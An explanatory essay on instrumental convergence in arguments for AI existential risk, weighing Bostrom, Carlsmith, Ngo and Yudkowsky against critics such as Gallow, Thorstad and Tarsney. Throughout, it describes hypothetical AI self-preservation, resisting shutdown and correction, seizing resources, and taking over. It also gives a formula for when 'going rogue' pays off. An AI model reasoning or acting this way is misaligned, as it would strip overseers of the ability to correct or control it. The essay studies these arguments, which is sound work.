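# The role of instrumental convergence in arguments for existential risk from AI

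## What does the instrumental convergence thesis say, and why do arguments for AI catastrophe need it?

Instrumental convergence is the idea, from the philosophy of artificial intelligence, that agents with very different aims will tend to want many of the same things as means to those aims, such as survival, resources and influence over what happens. It plays a large part in arguments that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith has made one such argument, the AI researcher Richard Ngo another, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute a third. All three arguments start from AI systems whose goals are somewhat wrong. They then need a reason why such a system would seek power over people rather than just do its job badly, and instrumental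 convergence is the usual reason.

A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake. An *instrumental goal* is something an agent wants because it helps to achieve another goal. Filing a tax return is an almost purely instrumental goal, and *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) suggests that it is also fairly convergent, meaning that it serves many different final goals. Someone who wants to sail round the world and someone who wants to raise three children both file, because trouble with the tax office would interfere with either plan. An observer could expect both to file without knowing anything else about them.

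### From "drives" to a thesis

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued for instrumental convergence in AI systems in *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper in the proceedings of the First AGI Conference (2008). The main example in the accompanying talk, whose transcript Omohundro (2009) posted as *AGI-08 Talk*, is a chess-playing robot. If the robot's only goal is to win at chess, and it is capable enough to recognize that it can't play once it is switched off, it will act to stay on. For similar reasons, Omohundro expected it to copy itself onto other machines and to take resources from whoever had them. The argument does not depend on the goal being chess, and Omohundro thought it applied however the system was built, whether as a neural network or a theorem prover.

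Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and said they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His claim is therefore about defaults, which careful designers might be able to change.

The argument rests on a further claim by Omohundro, that a self-improving system would in the limit behave like the rational agent of economic theory. Such an agent always picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the value it puts on each outcome, weighted by the outcome's probability and added up. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will waste money travelling in circles. Omohundro argued that a system able to inspect and rewrite itself would have reason to remove flaws like this. Later writers often assume an agent of this kind. Tarsney (2025) does so in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, while doubting the arguments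 that any sufficiently optimised agent must be one.

Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, described three ways to predict what a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would do. If its designers manage to give it a particular goal, one can predict that it will pursue that goal. If they build it by copying a human mind, it may inherit human motives. If neither applies, one can still ask what would be useful for almost any goal. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that several instrumental values are convergent, meaning that having them "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many different goals and in many kinds of situation, "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued" by intelligent agents of many sorts. Bostrom expected such predictions to work better for more intelligent agents, since they are more likely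 to notice what would help them.

The list of convergent goals is close to Omohundro's:

- Self-preservation. An agent that still exists next year can do things next year that advance its goal. It does not have to value survival for its own sake.
- Keeping its goals unchanged, or "goal-content integrity". If an agent's final goals change, its later efforts will go towards the new ones, and the present ones will probably go unmet.
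- Self-improvement. Better reasoning and more information make for better decisions, whatever the decisions are about.
- Technology. Better tools turn the same inputs into more of what the agent wants.
- Resources. With good enough technology, matter, energy, space and time can go into almost any project.

Bostrom attaches exceptions to several of these. An agent with reliable advisers may not need to be clever itself, and new technology can take more resources to develop than it returns. An agent that wants others to trust its promises may benefit from changing its own goals so that it cares about keeping its word. Other writers dispute single entries. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a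 survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, report the legal scholar Peter Salib's objection that an AI might be unable to control the goals of its improved successor, and so might see self-improvement as a risk to avoid. The thesis could still hold without an entry or two, because it is a claim about "several" instrumental values and does not depend on these five.

Resources probably matter most for the argument about catastrophe, since people and AI systems could end up competing for them. But some modest goals seem to give an AI no reason to seek resources, which is a challenge to the thesis. Gallow (2024) points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that if an AI wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stockpiling resources would just delay the milk. Bostrom describes a modest goal that does give an AI reason to acquire resources. An AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips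 could make them and then go on acquiring resources indefinitely, in order to check and recheck that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check adds less than the one before, but the AI has no reason to stop if it has nothing better to do and checking doesn't interfere with anything else it wants. Both examples are sound, and they differ in whether gathering resources sets back something the agent cares about.

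Most later discussion groups the whole list under the term "power". Tarsney notes that the concept plays little explicit role in Omohundro's and Bostrom's papers, but thinks that many if not all of the entries fit under it, since a dead agent has no power to pursue its goals and money or information gives an agent more. Carlsmith (2022) writes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition". Gallow replies that if "power" only means the ability to pursue one's own ends, then of course it is useful, but this doesn't show that an AI's gaining it would leave people with less.

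### Why a bad goal is not enough

Bostrom's paper pairs instrumental convergence with the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. A superintelligence's only final goal could be to calculate the digits of pi or count the grains of sand on Boracay. If so, we can't assume that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is good and then do it. But the orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. Bostrom notes in a footnote that it doesn't establish how easy it would be to give a superintelligence a particular goal. It also doesn't establish how much harm a bad goal would do.

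Misaligned behaviour is unintended behaviour that arises from problems with an AI system's objectives, and the harm it causes could be quite limited. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but because of a problem with its objectives, it supplies only one of them during certain storms. People in the second town may suffer badly, but humanity as a whole is in no danger. The case would be very different if the system began hacking into other computers to plan its deliveries better, or resisted when the operators tried to take it off the grid. Carlsmith calls this misaligned power-seeking, meaning active efforts by an AI system to gain or keep power in unintended ways because of problems with its objectives.

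So an argument for catastrophe has to get from the first kind of case to the second for systems that nobody has built yet and whose goals nobody knows. The instrumental convergence thesis makes this look feasible. Bales and colleagues give the example of an AI that wants to prove mathematical theorems. The theorems are harmless, but the AI could use money to hire research assistants or to pay for computers that search for proofs, and people also want money and computers. Bales and colleagues describe two ways this could lead to conflict once AI systems seek power on a large scale. The systems might take resources that people depend on, and they might disempower people to stop them from interfering. Bostrom's pi-calculating AI has both reasons for conflict, because people might threaten its work and their bodies are physical material that it could use.

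This reasoning does not require the AI to hate anyone or to value power for its own sake. A commenter on the forum post *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment* remembers two views that were surprisingly popular when these arguments first appeared. One was that a smarter AI would necessarily be good, which the orthogonality thesis argues against. The other, which instrumental convergence argues against, was that an AI would not hurt people or take their resources unless it wanted to hurt them. Another participant in the thread objects that there has been "too big a jump" from refuting these views to concluding that AI is dangerous, because showing that an outcome is possible is far from showing that it is the default.

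Tarsney identifies two further premises needed to get from convergent power-seeking to catastrophe. The first is that developers will find it hard to be confident, before they release a system, that they have trained the tendency out of it. The second is that a system with superhuman abilities that values power as a means is catastrophically dangerous to people, for instance because it is likely to succeed.

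### Three strengths of the claim

Bostrom claims that certain things would be useful for a wide range of goals, and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Gallow argues that the second claim does not follow from the first, yet an argument for catastrophe needs it, because what happens to people depends on what an AI does. For example, a billion dollars would help Gallow with plenty of things, but Gallow values the time it would take to get the money more than the money itself, and the attempt might well fail. Talk of "incentives" blurs the difference between usefulness and pursuit, because saying that an AI has an incentive to acquire resources can mean either that it would be better off with them or that pursuing them is its best option, given the costs, risks and alternatives.

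Some people have replied to Gallow that a superintelligence would find all of this much less burdensome than a human does. Gallow answers that a burden is something an agent does not want, so anyone who assumes the burden is small is already guessing at the AI's desires. This seems half right. How much an agent minds doing something does depend on what it wants, but its chance of failure also depends on its abilities, and a more capable agent should fail less often at most things it tries. Greater capability therefore makes it easier to infer that an AI will pursue what is useful to it, though usefulness alone never guarantees pursuit.

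Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, divides Bostrom's sentence into two claims at the same place and adds a third, stronger claim that the sentence does not contain. Money illustrates all three claims.

| Claim | What it asserts | The case of money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal Realization | Certain things, such as power, would help to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. | Money is useful to nearly everyone. |
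| Goal Pursuit | A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. | Many people work for money. |
| Catastrophic Goal Pursuit | They would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. | Few people would rob a bank for money, and far fewer want to rule the world. |

Goal Realization considers goals one at a time, whereas Goal Pursuit concerns agents, which usually have several goals at once. Thorstad has many uses for money but would not rob a bank tomorrow, even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit also concerns how far an agent would go to gain power. An agent can want more power, and take some steps to get it, without being willing to do so at everyone else's expense. Thorstad thinks most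 people would turn down world domination because they find the prospect unappealing.

Part of the reason people don't rob banks is that they have scruples, and if the orthogonality thesis is true, a very capable AI might have none. So the comparison with people can't settle how an AI would behave. But it does show that some of the three claims can be true while others are false, and that knowing something is useful isn't enough to predict how far an agent will go to get it.

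Bostrom's official statement covers Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit. At the end of the paper, Bostrom goes further and says that the pi-calculating AI would have reason, "in many situations", to acquire unlimited resources and, if possible, to eliminate threats to itself. If it succeeded, the result could well be the catastrophe that Thorstad's strongest claim describes. But Bostrom's argument for unlimited acquisition is mostly about what Bostrom calls a singleton, an agent with no serious rivals or opposition. Bostrom adds that gathering resources may often not be worthwhile for agents that have no easy way to do it, and that the same may be true of agents that compete with others of similar power.

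Other authors use the term "instrumental convergence" for a weaker claim. Bales and colleagues define it as the claim that certain subgoals are *useful* for a wide variety of final goals, which is Goal Realization, and then say that one "might expect" advanced systems to pursue them. Thorstad finds the same pattern in several other papers, and argues that the leading defences of the thesis do not establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. So when reading Carlsmith, Ngo, and Yudkowsky and Soares, it helps to ask which of the three claims each argument's conclusion needs and which its reasons support.

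## Where does the thesis carry weight in Carlsmith's argument?

Carlsmith wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. It was released in April 2021 and reissued in June 2022. It divides the case for catastrophe into six premises and assigns a probability to each, so it should be possible to find where the argument uses instrumental convergence.

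The premises are about what Carlsmith calls *APS systems*, which have three properties:

- Advanced capability. The system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion.
- Agentic planning. It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness. Its model is good enough to represent what power would do for it, for example what would happen if it had more computers or stopped people from switching it off.

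AlphaGo plans its moves but has no strategic awareness, because it models only the Go board. Carlsmith included planning and strategic awareness in his definition with the convergence argument in mind, since without them the usefulness of power would not affect what a system does.

Each credence in the table assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Credence |
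| --- | --- |
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable. | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% |
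| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. | 40% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe. | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5% and treats as tentative. Low and high inputs gave results from about 1% to 40%, and Carlsmith's central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on mood. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10% but did not change the six original probabilities. The first two are now over five years old, and anyone who treats those two premises as certain today gets about 10% from the remaining four.

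### From misaligned to power-seeking

None of the six premises is the instrumental convergence thesis, and where the thesis enters the argument depends on the wording of premise 3. In the abstract of *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, premise 3 is only that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive. Power-seeking first appears in premise 4, so the thesis is needed to connect the two. In the introduction, and again where Carlsmith assigns the credences, premise 3 is about systems that seek power. The 40% credence in premise 3 therefore covers both the difficulty of getting objectives right and the tendency of bad objectives to produce power-seeking. Carlsmith gives no separate figure for that tendency.

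This makes it hard to tell how much a weaker thesis would lower the probability of the conclusion. Suppose a sceptical reader halves the probability of premise 3, thinking that fewer flawed systems would seek power. The product falls to 2.6%. If the reader also halves the probability of premise 4, thinking that power-seeking systems would less often go far enough to cause a trillion dollars of damage, it falls to 1.3%. The second cut may be unwarranted, because premise 4 assumes premise 3. A reader assessing premise 4 has to assume that many systems that are attractive to deploy would seek power, and should therefore be less sceptical. Carlsmith warns that people often fail to update on earlier premises like this. The halving is arbitrary, but doubts about the thesis can affect more than one premise.

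Carlsmith's version of the thesis is narrower than Bostrom's, which covers intelligent agents of many sorts. It applies to APS systems whose misaligned behaviour includes strategic planning for problematic objectives. Carlsmith expects such systems, "in general and by default", to seek power in misaligned ways too, on at least some of the inputs they could physically receive.

If the electrical-grid AI that sometimes supplies only one of its two towns is an APS system, it can work out that more computing power would help and that operators will remove the fault if they notice it. Carlsmith's thesis is that we should then expect that in some situations it would act on this. Its objectives are no more flawed than before, but it now has a reason to work against the people who would correct them.

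This is still weaker than what the six premises need. It covers every physically possible input, whereas premises 3 and 4 are about the inputs that systems will actually receive, and a system might be disposed to seize power only in situations that never arise. Carlsmith finds the practical question much harder to think about. The thesis also doesn't specify how much power a system would seek. Carlsmith mentions a robot police officer that pins down the wrong person but otherwise still follows instructions, which is a form of misaligned power-seeking that doesn't threaten humanity. So Carlsmith's thesis is a version of Goal Pursuit for a restricted class of agents. Anything like Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which Thorstad thinks the argument needs and lacks, has to come from premises 4 and 5, where Carlsmith relies on further considerations such as careless developers and poor international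 coordination.

Carlsmith does offer some experimental evidence that AI systems can discover the usefulness of resources. OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world containing blocks and ramps. The hiders earned rewards for staying out of sight and the seekers for spotting them, but neither team earned anything for touching the objects. The hiders still learned to barricade themselves in with blocks. When the seekers learned to get past the barricade with a ramp, the hiders learned to take the ramp first and lock it in with them. This is a small example of Goal Pursuit, but the hiders gave up very little by taking a ramp and, as Carlsmith notes, nobody was trying to train them not to. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about systems whose developers penalise power-seeking whenever they see it.

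### Objections to the step

Many people plan strategically all their lives without seeming to want much power. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith attributes this to their circumstances. Most people are about as capable as their peers, laws and social pressure hold them back, and they have ethical objections to many ways of getting ahead. For most of them, it makes little sense to devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. This is a good reply, but it only shows that people go after power when they have to give up almost nothing for it. It leaves open what an AI would do if gaining power required large sacrifices.

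Some critics, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, attribute human power-seeking to an evolutionary history that AI systems will not share. Carlsmith answers that his argument does not depend on AI systems resembling humans, because power helps an agent achieve its objectives whatever process produced the agent. But he takes seriously a stronger version of the objection, which is that nobody was trying to prevent power-seeking as humans evolved, whereas AI developers will be, so perhaps they will find it fairly easy to prevent.

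Developers might succeed by training systems that never consider seizing power when they plan. Carlsmith calls this "a delicate dance". The grid AI would understand the world well enough to see that hacking would help, but would have to overlook this every time. The researcher Ben Garfinkel suggested to Carlsmith that humans offer a parallel, since people rarely consider plans involving murder. Carlsmith replies that murder rarely serves people's goals anyway, and expects they would consider it more often if it did. Developers might instead build systems that do consider seizing power but rate such plans poorly. Carlsmith suspects that the difficulty of this depends on how hard it is to give a system good objectives in general. None of this rules out success, and Carlsmith finds it plausible that training hard against visible power-seeking would help a lot.

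Even after these replies, Carlsmith lists the step among the "top candidates for ways that the abstractions employed might mislead". In 2021, he worried mainly about the concept of planning. His argument predicts power-seeking whenever a system is planning for a bad objective, power would promote that objective, and the system can recognize this. The prediction may fail if the system is a planner only in some loose sense. But it can also fail for a perfect planner, because an option can promote an objective without being the best one available, as Gallow also argues.

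### When going rogue is worth it

Carlsmith took up this second problem later. In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), Carlsmith complains that people too often leave instrumental convergence "amorphous", and admits to having done the same. In a footnote to an earlier version, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Carlsmith calls the 2021 report "somewhat guilty" of this and acknowledges that Garfinkel, Gallow, Thorstad and others had already raised similar points.

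The 2025 essay is about when an AI would "go rogue", meaning that it seeks power in problematic and unintended ways. Carlsmith divides the conditions for this into three groups. The *agency prerequisites* are that the AI can plan, that its plans drive its behaviour, that it sticks to them long enough to carry them out, and that it considers at least one plan that involves going rogue. A language model that writes a business plan on request might not meet the second condition, since it may not be choosing its words for their consequences.

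The *motivation prerequisites* are that the AI cares at least a little about some outcome in the world, and over a long enough period for power to be useful. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from more computers but have no time to break into them. Carlsmith expects future AI agents to meet roughly these two sets of conditions by default, because a good AI employee would need to meet them, and he thinks existing agents already meet many of them. The time horizon is less certain. Few customers need an AI that cares about the distant future, though some will want one that can help a company grow over five years.

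The earlier argument mostly left out the *incentive prerequisites*, which require that going rogue be the AI's best option overall, not just that some part of its motivation favours power. Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal about $10 million. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with it. If she does, she will have to abandon her life and live abroad under another identity, so the money is worth less to her than it would be at home. If she fails, the police may catch her. She would also have to lie and steal, and she already has a job that she may like. The fact that almost anyone could use $10 million is therefore little help in predicting whether she will steal it.

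Carlsmith explains the framework in words and diagrams. The following formula is a restatement of it and does not appear in the essay. Going rogue is rational when

p(A − I) − (1 − p)F > S

Here p is the chance of success, A is the value of what the AI would gain, I is how much it dislikes what it would have to do to succeed, F is how bad failure would be, and S is the value of its best option that doesn't involve going rogue. The formula simplifies the framework, since Carlsmith does not assume that an AI strictly maximises expected value.

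If S and F are both 100, a failed attempt leaves the AI 200 points worse off than if it had behaved. The table gives the value that success must exceed for going rogue to make sense.

| Case | p | I | A must exceed | Gain needed over S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success almost certain, no inhibitions in the way | 0.999 | 0 | 100.2 | 0.2 |
| Success likely, some inhibitions | 0.9 | 20 | 142.2 | 42.2 |
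| Even odds, some inhibitions | 0.5 | 20 | 320 | 220 |

When success is almost certain, the AI only has to prefer what success would bring very slightly. A very weak thesis is enough to establish that, because control of the world would help at least a little with most goals. At even odds, the AI has to gain more from success than it would lose from failure, and the usefulness of power alone gives us no reason to expect that.

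### How much depends on easy takeover

Carlsmith thinks that much of the classic writing on AI risk is based on the almost-certain case, in which a single superintelligence has a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for it to achieve complete world domination. Carlsmith assumes something a bit stronger, that the AI can also take over by many different routes. The possibility of failure then hardly matters, and the AI's inhibitions matter much less. An AI with an inhibition against lying can look for a route that requires no lies, or only lies that its own definition doesn't cover.

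Bostrom's example of an AI that has to make one paperclip, and takes over the world to be extra sure that it has, makes sense only under conditions like these. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith points out that the plan looks worse if it carries even a 1% risk that someone will shut the AI down and destroy the paperclip. If the AI is already 99.9% sure that the paperclip exists, taking over the world can raise that by at most 0.1 percentage points, which is not worth a 1% risk of losing it.

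Near-certain success also doesn't guarantee that an AI would choose to take over, because A is the value of the particular takeover available to it. Carlsmith notes that you might like to be given a flourishing kingdom, but not one reduced to a nuclear wasteland. An AI may also care about things that a takeover would interrupt. Someone who wants a paperclip and a week with their family might reasonably stay home rather than spend a month hacking and building infrastructure. One can always reply that a sufficiently powerful AI would get the kingdom intact and see its family too, but each such reply requires assuming even more power.

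An argument that assumes less about the AI's power therefore needs a stronger version of the thesis. This is awkward for Carlsmith's 2021 report, which puts less emphasis than other writers do on scenarios in which one actor comes to dominate the world, and does not treat it as "a foregone conclusion" that power-seeking systems would succeed. Both positions are sensible, but they mean that many of the systems in premises 3 to 5 would face real risks in seeking power. For those systems, the argument has to show more than that power would be useful.

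Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent agent would have a decisive strategic advantage if capabilities rose extremely fast. This is not obvious, though, because many slightly weaker AI systems would exist by then, and some would be helping to guard the agent. Carlsmith is less optimistic about avoiding a broader vulnerability, in which several powerful AI systems could together disempower humanity if they chose to and efforts to restrict them failed. However, anyone who argues from several systems has more to explain, including why all the relevant ones are misaligned and why they would make deals with each other rather than with people.

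Commenters also disagree about S, the value of behaving well. One commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* argues that an AI could sell its labour lawfully and buy a "gargantuan number of paperclips", so even an easy takeover might not be worthwhile. Another expects almost no overlap between such an AI's values and ours, and so thinks it would see almost no value in any benign alternative. The thesis can't settle this, because the answer depends on what the AI wants and what people can offer it.

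### Power when the goals are unknown

Tarsney reaches a similar conclusion about easy takeover more formally. He considers an agent that maximises expected utility. We know nothing about its final goals, so it is no more likely to favour one outcome than another. Tarsney defines power as the ability to bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. If one situation gives the agent every option that another does and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first expands its options in every direction, as extra money or energy might, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

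Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and then the theory may give no prediction. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent must choose between two abilities. A "veto" lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. A "boost" lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving the others at a sixth each. An agent that is happy with all but one of the outcomes prefers the veto, because it can be sure of avoiding the bad one. An agent that wants only one of them prefers the boost, because the boost gives that outcome a chance of a half and the veto only a third. Tarsney generalizes this case to prove that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and also predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose.

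Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, avoids this problem because no expected utility maximiser could do better, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks convergence is more predictive for AI systems with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It may be relatively uninformative about systems that have rivals, where seeking power is risky and rules out other goals they might have.

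The proofs leave out two possibilities that affect the risk of catastrophe. One is that an agent might dislike seeking power as such, as in Carlsmith's "inhibition", and Tarsney accepts that no goal would then be certain to attract every agent. The other is that one agent's power may not come at another's expense. For example, if friends ordering a pizza would each go along with any suggestion, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. Tarsney expects power to come at least partly at others' expense once agents want different things and refuse to defer, but does not prove this. Tarsney also leaves for later work the calculation that "would be most interesting", which is how likely a superintelligent agent would be to seek power when its chance of success is limited and failure would leave it much worse off.

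## How do Ngo's and Yudkowsky's arguments depend on it?

Ngo and Yudkowsky both rely on instrumental convergence. Ngo focuses mostly on whether AI systems will be the sort of agent it applies to, while Yudkowsky largely assumes they will be.

### Ngo's second species

Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, sets out what he calls the "second species" argument. People control the world to a greater extent than any other species because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. If they build machines that are better at this and don't want to obey them, humanity could become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Ngo argues that, without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that four things will be true:

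1. We will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will be misaligned with ours, so that they aim at outcomes we don't want, at the expense of what we do want.
4. The development of such AIs would lead to their gaining control of humanity's future.

As with Carlsmith's six premises, none of these is the instrumental convergence thesis. Ngo uses the thesis when explaining how AIs might end up with power over people. They might seek power as a means to other goals, want it for its own sake, or gain it without aiming for it, for example because people gave it to them. An AI that plays the stock market brilliantly without understanding how this affects society would gain power in the third way.

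Only the first route needs the thesis, though the second is related to it. If resources help with most training tasks, training will often reward an AI for gathering them, and the AI may come to want resources whether or not they serve any other purpose. The usefulness of power would then help explain the AI's goal, but the AI would never have to work out that power is useful.

Ngo concentrates on the first route. He states the thesis in its weakest form, Goal Realization, and adds that it leads to danger only when an agent's final goals are large enough in scale to benefit from the instrumental goals, and the agent identifies and pursues those instrumental goals "even when it leads to extreme outcomes". He calls this set of traits goal-directed agency.

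An agent that fits this description and has misaligned goals comes close to satisfying Catastrophic Goal Pursuit by definition, so Ngo doesn't have to show that intelligent agents in general would go to extremes. But he does have to show that developers are likely to build some that would, and that is a large part of premise 2. In the report's conclusion, Ngo says he is least confident about premise 2, assuming for each premise that the earlier ones are true.

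### What makes an agent goal-directed

Ngo breaks goal-directed agency down into six traits. Each is a matter of degree, and an AI could be very capable while scoring low on some.

| Trait | What it involves | A capable AI that might lack it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-awareness | Understanding that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world | A physics model whose picture of the world leaves out the model itself |
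| Planning | Considering a wide range of plans, including long ones | A question-answering system that only ever plans to solve one subproblem after another |
| Consequentialism | Choosing between plans by the value of their outcomes | A system that follows rules about how to act, as people often do |
| Scale | Making choices that are sensitive to effects far away and far in the future | A system that cares only about small-scale events |
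| Coherence | Being unified behind the single plan it judges best | A system made of modules that want different things |
| Flexibility | Adapting its plans as circumstances change | A system that can carry out a plan that many AIs made together, but can't rethink it |

A calculator probably has none of these traits. A satellite navigator is slightly consequentialist, since it sends drivers around congestion. Even an AI with all six traits might be harmless if it had the right goals. Ngo says that a highly agentic AI with the goal of remaining subordinate to humans might never seek influence.

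Ngo doubts that intelligence brings these traits, and thinks they won't arise unless training selects for them. The skills people find hardest are often the easiest for AI, so an AI might do scientific research before it has anything like human desires. On the other hand, agents that plan ahead will usually do better in complex environments, and companies will want AIs that can find their own ways to do a task.

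Developers have since moved in this direction. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, writes that AI systems become more coherent over the long term as they become more capable, because they need that coherence for longer tasks. This trend makes planning and coherence look more likely than they did in 2020. It is weaker evidence about scale, because an AI could spend a week on a software project without caring what happens to the world afterwards.

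Ngo accepts that training tasks will be much smaller than many of the tasks we care about, so training won't select directly for very large goals. He expects small goals to grow instead. In his view, an agent's goals are made up of its concepts, and an intelligent agent can apply those concepts to new situations that resemble the old ones. An agent trained in a simulation might carry its attitudes over to similar things in the much larger real world, and agents that compete in a small game might learn to want to outcompete each other at any scale. His main precedent is humans, some of whom now try to influence events several centuries away, even though evolution never selected for caring about such events. Developers may also encourage this growth deliberately, because an AI that runs a company has to weigh consequences around the world over years or decades.

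The human precedent is hard to interpret, as Ngo recognises. Evolution also gave people a direct drive towards power, so it isn't clear how much of their ambition comes from reasoning about what power is good for. Many people also never develop goals on this scale.

In an online discussion of the report, a commenter asked Ngo about a standard example, an AI that turns the solar system into computers to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture. Ngo answered that the example doesn't explain what it means to "give" an AI a goal. Suppose an AI earns rewards for solving maths problems and never has a chance to seize resources during training. It might learn the goal of solving problems by any means possible, or the goal of solving them by thinking about them.

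Ngo also described someone who wants a coffee and could order ten to be a little surer that at least one arrives. Most people wouldn't, and only partly because of the expense. Their goal is "get a coffee", not "ensure that I have coffee with maximum probability". Bostrom's AI that keeps checking its 32 paperclips has the second kind of goal. Ngo was "pretty uncertain" which kind AI systems would have by default, so it is equally uncertain how many of them the thesis would apply to.

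Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, make the same point about systems built from large neural networks. An AI whose only goal is to fetch coffee has reason to survive until the coffee arrives, whereas "broadly-scoped" goals, which cover long periods or large scales, give an AI reason to seek power on a similar scale. As an example of how goals might broaden, they cite InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English and that then also followed them in French. However, the goal that broadened was one its developers wanted.

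AIs could also take over without any of them going to extremes. Ngo points out that humans came to dominate the world over millennia with no unified plan. Many individuals each expanded their influence a little, by inventing a slightly better tool or exploring slightly further. He suggests that AIs that have competed with each other in training might also seek influence in the short term. If their gains added up and people failed to respond, the middle claim, Goal Pursuit, could be enough for catastrophe. But people would have much longer to notice and respond than in a sudden takeover.

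### Yudkowsky's case against correction

In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Yudkowsky starts by assuming that readers know what orthogonality and instrumental convergence are "and why they're true", and tells anyone who doesn't to find a different introduction. In most of the numbered points that follow, he argues that developers will fail to make a powerful AI safe on the first attempt that matters. He would consider an AI safe enough if it could carry out some hugely important task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

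The arguments rely on the thesis mainly for two points about *corrigibility*, which is an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being shut down before achieving it. Yudkowsky concludes that corrigibility is "anti-natural to consequentialist reasoning". He reports that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute could not work out a coherent formula for an agent that accepts being shut down but doesn't try to cause its own shutdown. He compares the task to taking a system that has learned arithmetic and training it to answer, as a special case, that 222 + 222 = 555. The system might give that answer in training, but he expects the exception to fail on problems far outside its training data.

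In these arguments, the thesis is meant to explain both why an AI with bad goals would be dangerous and why developers couldn't easily repair it. The second explanation needs a strong form of Goal Pursuit, because the tendency to resist correction has to survive training that discourages it. Omohundro claimed only that the drives would be present unless designers counteracted them.

The arithmetic comparison assumes part of what Yudkowsky needs to prove. Whether an agent should resist being switched off depends on what it wants, unlike the answer to a sum. Ngo's AI that aims to remain subordinate makes no mistake in letting itself be switched off. In an earlier version of this argument, Yudkowsky called deference an unusually "anti-natural" shape for thought. Ngo objected that the argument relies on an intuitive distinction between natural and unnatural ways of thinking, which researchers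 had done little to investigate. The institute's failure to find a formula is some evidence that a corrigible agent is hard to define, but weaker evidence that training can't produce one. In a written dialogue with Yudkowsky, Ngo was uncertain how hard alignment would be, but thought that in some important respects the last decade's evidence suggested it would be easier than expected.

### The argument of the book

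*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares, presents the case to a general audience. Hiscott (2025), in *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, gives its central prediction as the loss of human control, which the book treats as the default outcome of building superhuman AI. The argument has three main steps:

1. Training gives an AI preferences that nobody intended.
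2. Those preferences are best served in a world without us.
3. A superintelligence would be able to bring that world about.

The main support for the first step is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who passed on their genes, but it produced people who want other things and use contraception. Similarly, training an AI to be helpful might make it want something that merely coincided with being helpful during training. This step is about where goals come from and doesn't depend on the instrumental convergence thesis.

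The argument uses the thesis in its second step. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page in the book's online material, explains that an AI's ultimate goals are hard to predict but the means to them are more predictable. Similarly, drivers have many destinations, but almost all of them sometimes need to stop for fuel. Soares said on the Clearer Thinking podcast that if AIs don't care about us and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, another page on the book's site, Yudkowsky and Soares say the most likely outcome is that the AI consumes the Earth for resources and wipes out humanity in the process.

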